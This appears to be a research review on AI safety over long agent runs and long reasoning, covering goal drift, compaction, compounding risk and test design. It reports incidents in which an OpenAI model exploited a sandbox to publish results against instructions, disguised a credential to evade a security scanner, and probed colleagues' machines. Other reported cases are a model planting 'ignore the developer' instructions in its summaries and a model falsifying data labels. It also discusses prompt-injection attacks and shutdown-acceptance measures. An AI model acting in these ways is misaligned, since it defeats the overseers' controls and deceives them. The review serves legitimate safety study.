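Gamage recommends repeating restrictions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, when agents follow them less reliably the further back they were stated. Reminders might help less when the agent's history already contains wrong actions. In the simulated fund, several models already had the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong stocks.

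Agents that store notes between sessions need a similar safeguard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of memory systems that condense old notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Storing each note with a label stating how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

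### The longest runs measured

The longest runs in the two goal-drift studies had 74 steps and a little over 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of Claude Fable 5.2's context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly at that length, and Arike and colleagues concluded that their simulation was too easy to measure drift in models that capable.

Salle and colleagues tracked rules for longer, through about 30 compactions in runs limited to six hours. Few runs reached that many compactions, and the figures measure whether the rules were still in the summaries, not whether the agent obeyed them. The 30-hour mathematics job that Anthropic describes lasted five times as long as the six-hour limit.

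## Do long runs bring failures that short tests cannot show?

Some failures build up gradually, so a slightly longer test would reveal them. Salmani and Lewis, for example, measured an early fall in safe replies. Other failures need a situation that a short run never produces, so a model can get a perfect score on a short test only because it had no opportunity to fail. Compaction may have been such a situation for Summer Yue's inbox agent.

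### An OpenAI model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

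In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules instead, under which entrants submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

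In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to retrieve those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It explained, both to the user and in its reasoning text, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

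Earlier models had also tried the speedrun, but they found no weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. OpenAI says previous models would stop and return to the user when they met such barriers. Their good record therefore depended partly on a lack of persistence, and developers train models to be persistent because persistence makes them useful.

If a tester had stopped the speedrun after 30 minutes and counted only escapes, the persistent model and its predecessors would all have scored zero. Counting attempts as well might have set the persistent model apart, because it would probably have spent part of that time probing the sandbox. An even shorter test could show part of the failure, by giving a model two conflicting instructions about where to post a result and checking which it follows. Only the search, which turned a wrong choice of instruction into a real leak,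 needs a long run.

Controls that check one action at a time can also miss harm in long runs. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. In the scanner case, the first block also gave the model information about what the scanner could detect. A test that ends at the first blocked action would count the scanner as successful.

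### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It built new tests from the incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in use. It added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session so the user can decide whether to continue. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

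OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. This is a gradual weakening, like the drift in the simulated investment fund. OpenAI says that after it trained the model to remember instructions, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". It doesn't say how long those runs were, how it measured alignment, or how large the improvement was. It also doesn't say whether the instructions had been lost through compaction or were still in the context, and these two problems would need different fixes.

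The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), doubts that forgetting was the real problem. He accepts that better memory may have helped somewhat, but thinks the model put its goal ahead of its instructions. The scanner case supports him, because the model wrote that it was circumventing the scanner, so it had not lost track of the barrier. The speedrun is less clear, because the model may have either forgotten the instruction to use only Slack or read the contest's rules as overriding it.

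To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, every command the model ran was freezing, and it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it did anything.

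OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. Mowshowitz objects that the replay mainly shows better detection, and that a better result would have been a model that rarely tried to circumvent its restrictions. OpenAI also warns that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour, partly because the model's choices are random. A successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

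The account gives almost no rates. It omits how many runs the model made, how many went wrong, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught before and after the changes, and how often the monitor stopped harmless work. If serious incidents had originally occurred once in 1,000 runs and nothing had improved, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in the next 200. The account is strong evidence that a long-running model can fail in ways its developer's tests miss, but we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

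### When a model reasons for longer

A run can also be long because the model writes a lot of reasoning before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In some trials they asked the model to reason more or less. In others they didn't specify an amount, collected five answers to each question, and ranked the answers by the length of their reasoning.

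One task described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. On questions with five distractions and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of real students' grades largely corrected this.

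Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about safety-relevant attitudes. In a typical question from the Survival Instinct set, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked how it feels. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning, but in only 47% with the most reasoning. o3's rate rose from 72% to 76% across its range of reasoning levels, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71% to 72%.

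A short test would have ranked Sonnet 4 and o3 correctly, but the gap between them more than doubled. The result is narrow, though. Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because it showed a clear trend, while most of the other sets showed flat or noisy ones. The questions also measure what a model writes about itself, not what it would do if someone tried to turn it off, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

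### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question about long reasoning. When a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when all the error is consistent and 1 when none of it is.

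The tasks included science questions, software repairs and the same kind of safety questions that Gema and colleagues had used. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the rise. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. On science questions and software repairs, the longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were more incoherent. They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in industrial accidents, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

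This conclusion goes further than the measure allows. If a model passes a single software test in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Incoherence is therefore 0.9 for a model that fails one time in ten and 0.1 for one that fails nine times in ten, so a highly incoherent model can fail very rarely. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. If a model has a small variance and a bias a thousand times smaller, its errors are highly incoherent, but this doesn't show that it won't pursue harmful goals.

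*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what causes longer attempts to vary more. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one could support several. The extra variation would then come from the questions, regardless of the model. Neither objection removes the correlation, which matters to testers whatever its cause. If failures after long reasoning vary from one attempt to the next, a single trial of each case will miss many of them.

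The incidents at OpenAI don't all fall into one category. Disguising a credential to get past a scanner looks purposeful, while trying to stop every accessible process because commands kept freezing looks more like an accident. Companies are more likely to notice and publish purposeful failures, so we can't tell from published incidents which kind is more common.

### Evidence that reasoning makes models safer

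An earlier OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), found large benefits from reasoning. It tested attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, at different levels of reasoning. Some attacks hid instructions in an arithmetic question, inside a passage the model had been told to ignore. Others hid them on a web page the model had to read. For an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

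Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules. The testers didn't know which of five reasoning levels the model was set to. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning helped little when an attacker could reword a harmful request until it sounded innocent. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the rules were ambiguous. Someone who wants to hide messages from a crisis helpline can ask about online privacy instead, and answering may break no rule.

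*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in open models that used 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens.

| What the test measured | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions planted in data | QwQ-32B | About 35% | About 75% | Wu and colleagues |
| Keeping a secret in its instructions | QwQ-32B | About 60% | About 80% | Wu and colleagues |
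| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | About 70% | About 70% | Wu and colleagues |
| Accepting being turned off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% | Gema and colleagues |
| Accepting being turned off | o3 | 72% | 76% | Gema and colleagues |

The two large improvements occurred because the prompts told the models exactly what to do, such as to ignore any other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. Refusing a harmful request depends more on judgement. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether four open reasoning models would refuse was largely determined before they wrote any visible reasoning. A simple classifier using a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome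 rarely changed.

Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning on and off, and between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome. Where the outcome changed, reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmless and harmful requests and the fourth refuse more of both, but it made none of them better at telling the two apart. These results may not carry over to long inputs in which the model has to work out the harmful purpose, because more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much safer on such inputs in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

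How a model learned to reason also affects its safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes two small models that began to write extended reasoning after fine-tuning. About 40% of their answers with this reasoning were harmful, and in two-thirds of those the reasoning had explicitly mentioned safety or ethics. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning protects models more if they are already robust. Reasoning seems to help a model apply safety training it already has, but not to replace training that is missing or damaged.

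### Requested length and natural length

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate the length a tester requests from the length a model reaches by itself. Hägele and colleagues found that requesting more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, but attempts that ran long by themselves were more incoherent. Similarly, Zaremba and colleagues found that higher reasoning levels made attacks less successful on average. But at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length.

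Unusually long reasoning may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. A confused model may repeat the same steps, and some attacks work by distracting it. In such cases, cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily make the answer safer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4 also got worse at counting when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. Still, a tester who compares only the average results at each setting could miss the longest and least reliable cases.

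Longer reasoning also carries more risk when other people can see it or when the model can act during it. Wu and colleagues checked whether a model's reasoning followed planted instructions, even if its final answer did not. By this measure, the rate at which one 14-billion-parameter model resisted the instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This does little harm if nobody sees the reasoning and the model takes no action before it answers, but an agent that calls tools while it reasons may act on a planted instruction before it reaches its answer.

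### Do long training runs create long-term goals?

The failures so far all occurred within a single task. A more serious worry is that training might give a model its own multi-year goal, which it could pursue by deceiving people and gaining power. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to doubt this in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself, not the company.

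Shah's argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. He says developers won't train on runs that last a year, but might on runs of "a week or a month at most". The host, Robert Wiblin, gives the limit as a week in his show notes. The natural prediction is that a model will learn to get a high score by the end of the run, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world would help only with a goal that has a much longer horizon, and this training gives little reason to expect a model to develop one.

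One possible reply is that the horizon may already be longer than a week. OpenAI's account describes models that may act autonomously for "hours, days, or even weeks", and the reply would hold if OpenAI also trains models on runs of that length. But OpenAI doesn't say how long its training runs are, and people can use a model for longer than any run in its training. A few weeks would also fit within the month that Shah allowed for.

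Shah acknowledges a weaker point in the argument, which is that training on short tasks might produce behaviour that generalises to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out. The goals "score highly by the end of this run" and "gain as much as possible over many years" could lead to the same actions on every training run of up to a month, just as the two filter rules agreed on every text of up to ten sentences. Shah is judging which goal training is more likely to produce. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and says that no satisfactory theory of it exists. He adds that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend well-meaning reasoning to fit its goal. That could happen with runs of any length.

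The incidents at OpenAI fit Shah's prediction quite well. A model that tries to retrieve other systems' solutions is seeking a high score on its current task, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a plan beyond that task. The incidents also show that a model doesn't need a long-term goal to break out of a sandbox. Shah's argument is about catastrophe, and it offers much less reassurance about leaks, stolen credentials or damaged systems.

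Shah also discusses a failure that might not appear in any test. A model with a harmful long-term goal might behave well until it had enough power to succeed. He thinks developers can study many of the underlying problems in advance, such as how to oversee a model more capable than its overseers, but says their methods would still have to work against a model that waits in this way. A longer test would not expose such a model unless the test also seemed to offer a real chance of success.

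## Are long runs worse, or do they only give more chances to fail?

An agent that takes 10,000 steps has 500 times as many chances to break a rule as one that takes 20. More of the long runs will therefore contain at least one violation even if the risk per step stays the same, an effect called compounding. To show that agents deteriorate over long runs, a tester first has to work out how much of this increase compounding alone would produce.

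### How a small risk compounds

Let h be the chance that an agent commits a violation at any one step, so that its chance of getting through the step cleanly is 1 − h. If h is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h, the chance of a violation at each step, is 1 in 10,000, a run of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of containing a violation and a run of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance. Runs of 10,000 steps average one violation, but some have two or more and 37% have none.

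Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before success becomes unlikely. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing a task falls to s when the task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two agents, even though one can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

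### What a clean short test leaves open

Suppose a tester watches 1,000 runs of 20 steps and sees no violations. The risk per step might be zero, but it might also be too small to show up in 20,000 steps. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the largest h that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − h)^20,000 = 0.05, so h ≈ 0.00015

That is about one violation in 6,700 steps. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean steps.)

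| Steps in the run | Chance of a violation if h is 1 in 10,000 | Highest chance the clean test allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 78% |

The test gives strong evidence about runs of 20 steps but almost none about runs of 10,000. If the risk per step is constant, the bound on it depends only on the total number of steps observed, so two clean runs of 10,000 steps would give the same bound as the 1,000 short ones. To lower the upper bound on the chance of failure in a 10,000-step run to 1%, the tester would need about 3 million clean steps, or 149,000 short runs or 298 long ones.

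The bound also shows how easily compounding can look like deterioration. Suppose the short test is clean, and the tester then finds a violation in half of the 10,000-step runs. A constant risk of about 1 in 14,400 per step would produce this result in the long runs, and with that risk the short test would still come out clean a quarter of the time.

### When the formula is wrong

The formula can badly overestimate the danger if violations cluster in a few runs. Suppose 1% of tasks tempt the agent, giving it a 1% risk of a violation at each step, and the other 99% carry no risk. The average risk per step is 1 in 10,000, as before, and 0.18% of 20-step runs contain a violation instead of 0.2%. No short test of practical size would detect that difference. But because each run stays with one task, only 1% of 10,000-step runs would contain a violation, instead of the 63% the formula predicts.

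If a long run instead consists of 500 unrelated 20-step tasks, it will probably include some of the tempting ones, and the chance of a violation is again about 60%. To extrapolate, a tester therefore needs to know whether long runs continue one situation or pass through many.

Tests of ability give some support to the assumption of constant risk. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that it fitted METR's results on software and research tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord measured risk per minute that a task takes a human, not per step. Under this model an agent has a half-life, so one that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimated these lengths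 at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25.

Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't establish this. Such a curve combines many tasks, each observed at one length. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The risk then appears to fall with length even if it is constant, or rising, within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

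Zhao shows that running the same tasks twice helps determine whether the risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at one-hour tasks should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If it rises, the two-hour attempt should succeed less often. In an earlier release of METR's data, this comparison was evidence against a constant or falling risk for all five leading models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao adds that human time may measure difficulty too loosely for the test to work, and that settling the question requires observing the same task at several lengths.

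Safety testers can avoid some of these problems by estimating the risk at each step directly. The risk at step 50 is the number of runs with their first violation at step 50, divided by the number still clean when that step began. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to when an agent ends an episode by making a claim. Its model gives each of 20 steps its own baseline risk and treats agents that never made a claim as observed only up to step 20. But the estimated risk can fall even if no individual run becomes safer, because if some runs are riskier than others, the risky ones drop out early and leave the safer ones behind.

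The formula also ignores recovery. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can fix it later, so multiplying step accuracies may understate its success. Recovery matters less when counting violations, because deleting an inbox still counts as one however well the agent behaves afterwards. However, if a check has an independent 90% chance of catching each violation before it does harm, the chance of a harmful violation in the 10,000-step example drops from 63% to 9.5%.

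### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a long task departs from what compounding predicts. They first divide the task into stages that a tester can check, then run the agent on each stage from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If qᵢ is its success rate on stage i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

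P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The agent then does the whole task without any resets, which gives P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

residual = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

A residual of zero means performance on the short stages correctly predicted performance on the long task. A positive residual means the agent did worse than predicted, and a negative one means it did better, perhaps because it learned from feedback or corrected its mistakes.

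In the paper's example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted success rate for the full run is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. On a log scale, about a third of the drop from 80% to 10% is compounding that the stage scores already imply, so anyone who compared only those two rates would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the length of the task.

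We can also divide the residual among the stages. Let rᵢ be the success rate on stage i during full runs, counting only runs in which every earlier stage succeeded. Stage i contributes ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), and the contributions add up to the whole residual. Peng and colleagues give illustrative contributions, which imply the success rates in the third column.

| Repair | Success from a prepared start | Success in the full run | Contribution |
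|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The third repair contributes most, so a tester would investigate it first. But the table shows only where the problem appeared, and it may have started earlier. For example, the agent might have damaged a file during the first repair and not needed it until the third.

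For the same reason, we can't tell from the residual what caused it. The prepared start may give the agent correct code, an empty conversation and a clear statement of the next goal, all of which it lacks in the full run. Any of these could explain the gap. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which 8.9% of runs without compaction passed, but none of the 71 runs with it did. Compaction may have caused those failures, or it may have occurred mostly in runs that were already going badly.

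The choice of stages and starting points affects the size of the residual and can reverse its sign. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these choices in advance, trying several reasonable versions, and reporting a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. The estimate also needs many full runs. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs, the estimate is about 1.4 ± 0.6 by their formula for the margin of error, and nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs.

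### Applying the residual to safety

Peng and colleagues propose the residual for task success. The natural way to extend it to safety is to replace "succeeds at the stage" with "completes the stage without a violation". Suppose an agent completes each of 100 stages without a violation 99.9% of the time when the stages are tested separately. We would then expect 90.5% of full runs to have no violations. If only 60% have none, the residual is 0.41, and the average risk per stage has risen from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

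The prediction is imprecise when violations are rare. After the clean test of 1,000 short runs, the predicted share of clean 10,000-step runs could be from 22% to 100%. An observed share of 50% falls inside that range, so it doesn't establish that the residual is positive.

As with refusals, an agent can seem cautious when it is actually unable to do the task. An agent that gets stuck halfway through long runs has fewer opportunities to break rules, which could make the residual negative. Testers would therefore also need to report how much of the task it completed.

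### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that let them separate the length of a history from the errors in it. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested this way, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its trials.

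A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result through compounding alone. But Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, giving credit for a correct addition even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy scored this way fell as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the model's usual format, varied the share of wrong answers in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model that reads its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

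Errors in the history still reduced accuracy in models large enough to handle long runs. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors. Testing these models only on longer histories of correct answers would not have revealed this problem.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked on each turn afresh. Showing a non-reasoning model only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only because the task never requires anything older than the last total. Asking models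 to check their earlier answers didn't solve the problem.

Adding numbers is much simpler than what agents usually do, and it gives a model no reason to misbehave. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks, using another team's notes on why each run had failed. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates come from reading descriptions rather than changing the histories, so they suggest that the effect occurs elsewhere but don't measure its size.

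### Replacing a history of betrayal

A history can also contain other agents' behaviour. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games of up to 500 rounds. In these games, each player gains by being selfish, but all do better if they cooperate. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

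Longer histories contain more tokens and more old betrayals. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in one of the games but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and it fell again as the researchers restored more of the real rounds. The old betrayals therefore caused most of the drop in cooperation.

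Length may still have had an effect, since 78 rounds of perfect cooperation push strongly in the other direction and could have hidden it. A cleaner test of length would compare two cooperative rounds with 80 cooperative rounds. The decline also may not be a fault, because a player who has been cheated repeatedly has some reason to stop trusting, whereas a wrong total gives no reason to add the next number wrongly.

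That difference may help explain why reasoning had the opposite effect here. In the game where reasoning hurt it most, Llama 3.3 70B could see 80 rounds and cooperated in every round when it answered directly, but in only 6.9% of rounds when it first reasoned in writing. The written reasoning often listed past betrayals, which made retaliation easier to justify. Reasoning may help a model ignore history that is irrelevant to its next action, but make it respond more to history that seems relevant. Safety test results about reasoning on one kind of history may therefore not carry over to another.

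### Damage outside the conversation

Agents also change files, and a bad change remains even if the software clears the conversation. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 304 real software bugs arranged in 100 chains, usually three bugs long, where later repairs touch the same code as earlier ones. Seven models worked under three conditions, and the table averages their results over three ways of managing the context.

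| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed | Chains fixed completely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier repairs, new conversation | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| The agent's own earlier repairs, new conversation | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| The agent's own earlier repairs, same conversation | 36.9% | Not included here |

The second and third conditions differ only in whether the agent keeps its conversation, and keeping it made almost no difference on average. Most of the loss therefore came from the state of the code. The later bugs weren't harder, since GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs and 76% of third bugs when it started from correct code. When it started from its own code, it fixed 63% of first bugs and 28% of third bugs.

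The share of chains fixed completely fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. If we take the first figure as the prediction from separate stages, the horizon residual is ln(20/17), or only 0.16. The two results are compatible because an agent can complete a chain only if all its earlier repairs work, and after good repairs the code is close to the correct version. The damage appears mainly after a first failure, when the chain can no longer be fixed completely. The residual measures how length affects the chance of a perfect run, but not how one failure leads to others.

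Failures also cluster in the same data. If each bug had an independent 36.5% chance of success, agents would complete about 5% of three-bug chains, but they completed 17%. A safety tester should therefore report both how many runs contain a violation and how many violations each run contains. An agent that rarely breaks a rule but keeps breaking it once it starts needs a different safeguard from one that makes isolated slips.

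*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on bigger jobs. Agents had to add a series of features to seven software projects, with 98 milestones in all. Scores were above 80% when each milestone started from the correct code, but the best score was only 38% when agents built on their own work. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores can't be put into the residual formula, because they give partial credit and are not probabilities of success. The reset also changes the code and the history together, so this experiment, unlike ChainSWE, can't separate their effects. It does show that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate while breaking more and more of what had worked before. A test that checked only whether each new feature worked would have missed much of the decline. Similarly, steady progress on a task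 is poor evidence that an agent still respects the limits on how to do it.

### Which controls a claim of deterioration needs

If longer runs have a higher rate of violations, they are more dangerous, and someone deciding whether to use an agent may not need to know more than that. To show that the agent itself gets worse, a tester has to rule out compounding, where more steps give more chances to fail, and then the other explanations one at a time.

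| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent had more chances to fail | Compare the risk per step, or predict the full run from matched short stages |
| The later work was harder or more tempting | Give the agent the same late stage from a correct starting point |
| The history was longer | Vary the length of the history while keeping the mix of good and bad conduct the same |
| The history contained bad examples | Replace them with good ones of the same length |
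| The agent had damaged its files | Repair the files but keep the conversation, then do the reverse |
| The agent had lost an instruction | Put the instruction back and change nothing else |

Some safety experiments include one of these controls. Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each point in a conversation, so compounding can't explain why that share fell. LongGuard varied the length of texts made entirely of repeated harmful passages, so the longer texts were no more diluted than the shorter ones. Menon and colleagues gave agents histories that were all 30 steps long but differed in content. None of these studies used all of the controls, and Peng and colleagues found no study of long tasks that combined a prediction from matched stages with a full run and a targeted change.

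The two explanations call for different remedies. If an agent fails more often only because it takes more steps, clearing its conversation won't help, and the developer has to lower the risk per step or catch violations before they do harm. If its own earlier mistakes make it more likely to fail, clearing the conversation may restore its behaviour at the same length. In ChainSWE, starting a new conversation changed almost nothing, because the mistakes were already in the code.

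## What can a short test show, and how should tests for long use be built?

A developer who tests a model on short inputs and then declares it safe for long ones needs an argument connecting the two. Other industries write such arguments as safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats safety cases for AI as an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Even an informal safety case is useful because it shows which premise each piece of evidence bears on.

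### The argument, premise by premise

To conclude that a model will behave as well in long use as it did in a short test, a developer needs four premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule produces the behaviour at both sizes | The behaviour stays the same when testers add text or move the relevant passage | A rule that depends on shares, counts or position |
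| Short cases contain the same occasions for harm | Logs of real long runs show no kind of event that the test lacks | Compaction, a blocked action, a full disk |
| The risk per step is constant | Matched short stages correctly predict the full run | A positive horizon residual |
| The judge is equally reliable at both sizes | People label samples at each size, and the judge's error rates match | Recall that falls as outputs get longer |

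Repeating short tests doesn't help if they give the model no occasion to cause harm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote improper instructions into its own context summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. Agents normally write context summaries only when a long context is compacted, so a million one-reply tests would contain none.

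Errors in the premises can also offset one another. Suppose the risk measured in short tests is one violation in 20,000 steps, which predicts a violation in 9.5% of 2,000-step runs. In fact, the average risk per step is twice as high in long runs, and each run has a further 5% chance of a violation because the model loses an instruction. About 22% of the long runs then contain a violation. If the judge misses half of those runs, the measured rate is 11%. A tester with 100 long runs could not distinguish 11% from 9.5%, and would wrongly conclude that the short test had predicted long use correctly.

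### What short tests do well

A failure in a short test is much more informative than a pass. If a model explains how to make a weapon when someone asks in one sentence, we know it is unsafe without testing it on a 400-page document.

Quick tests also let developers fix a problem before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside assessment of whether OpenAI's model would help people evade the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for such help. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused them all. SecureBio could check the fix simply by running the same task again.

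Tests that are easy to repeat can find rare behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model over three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no cases.

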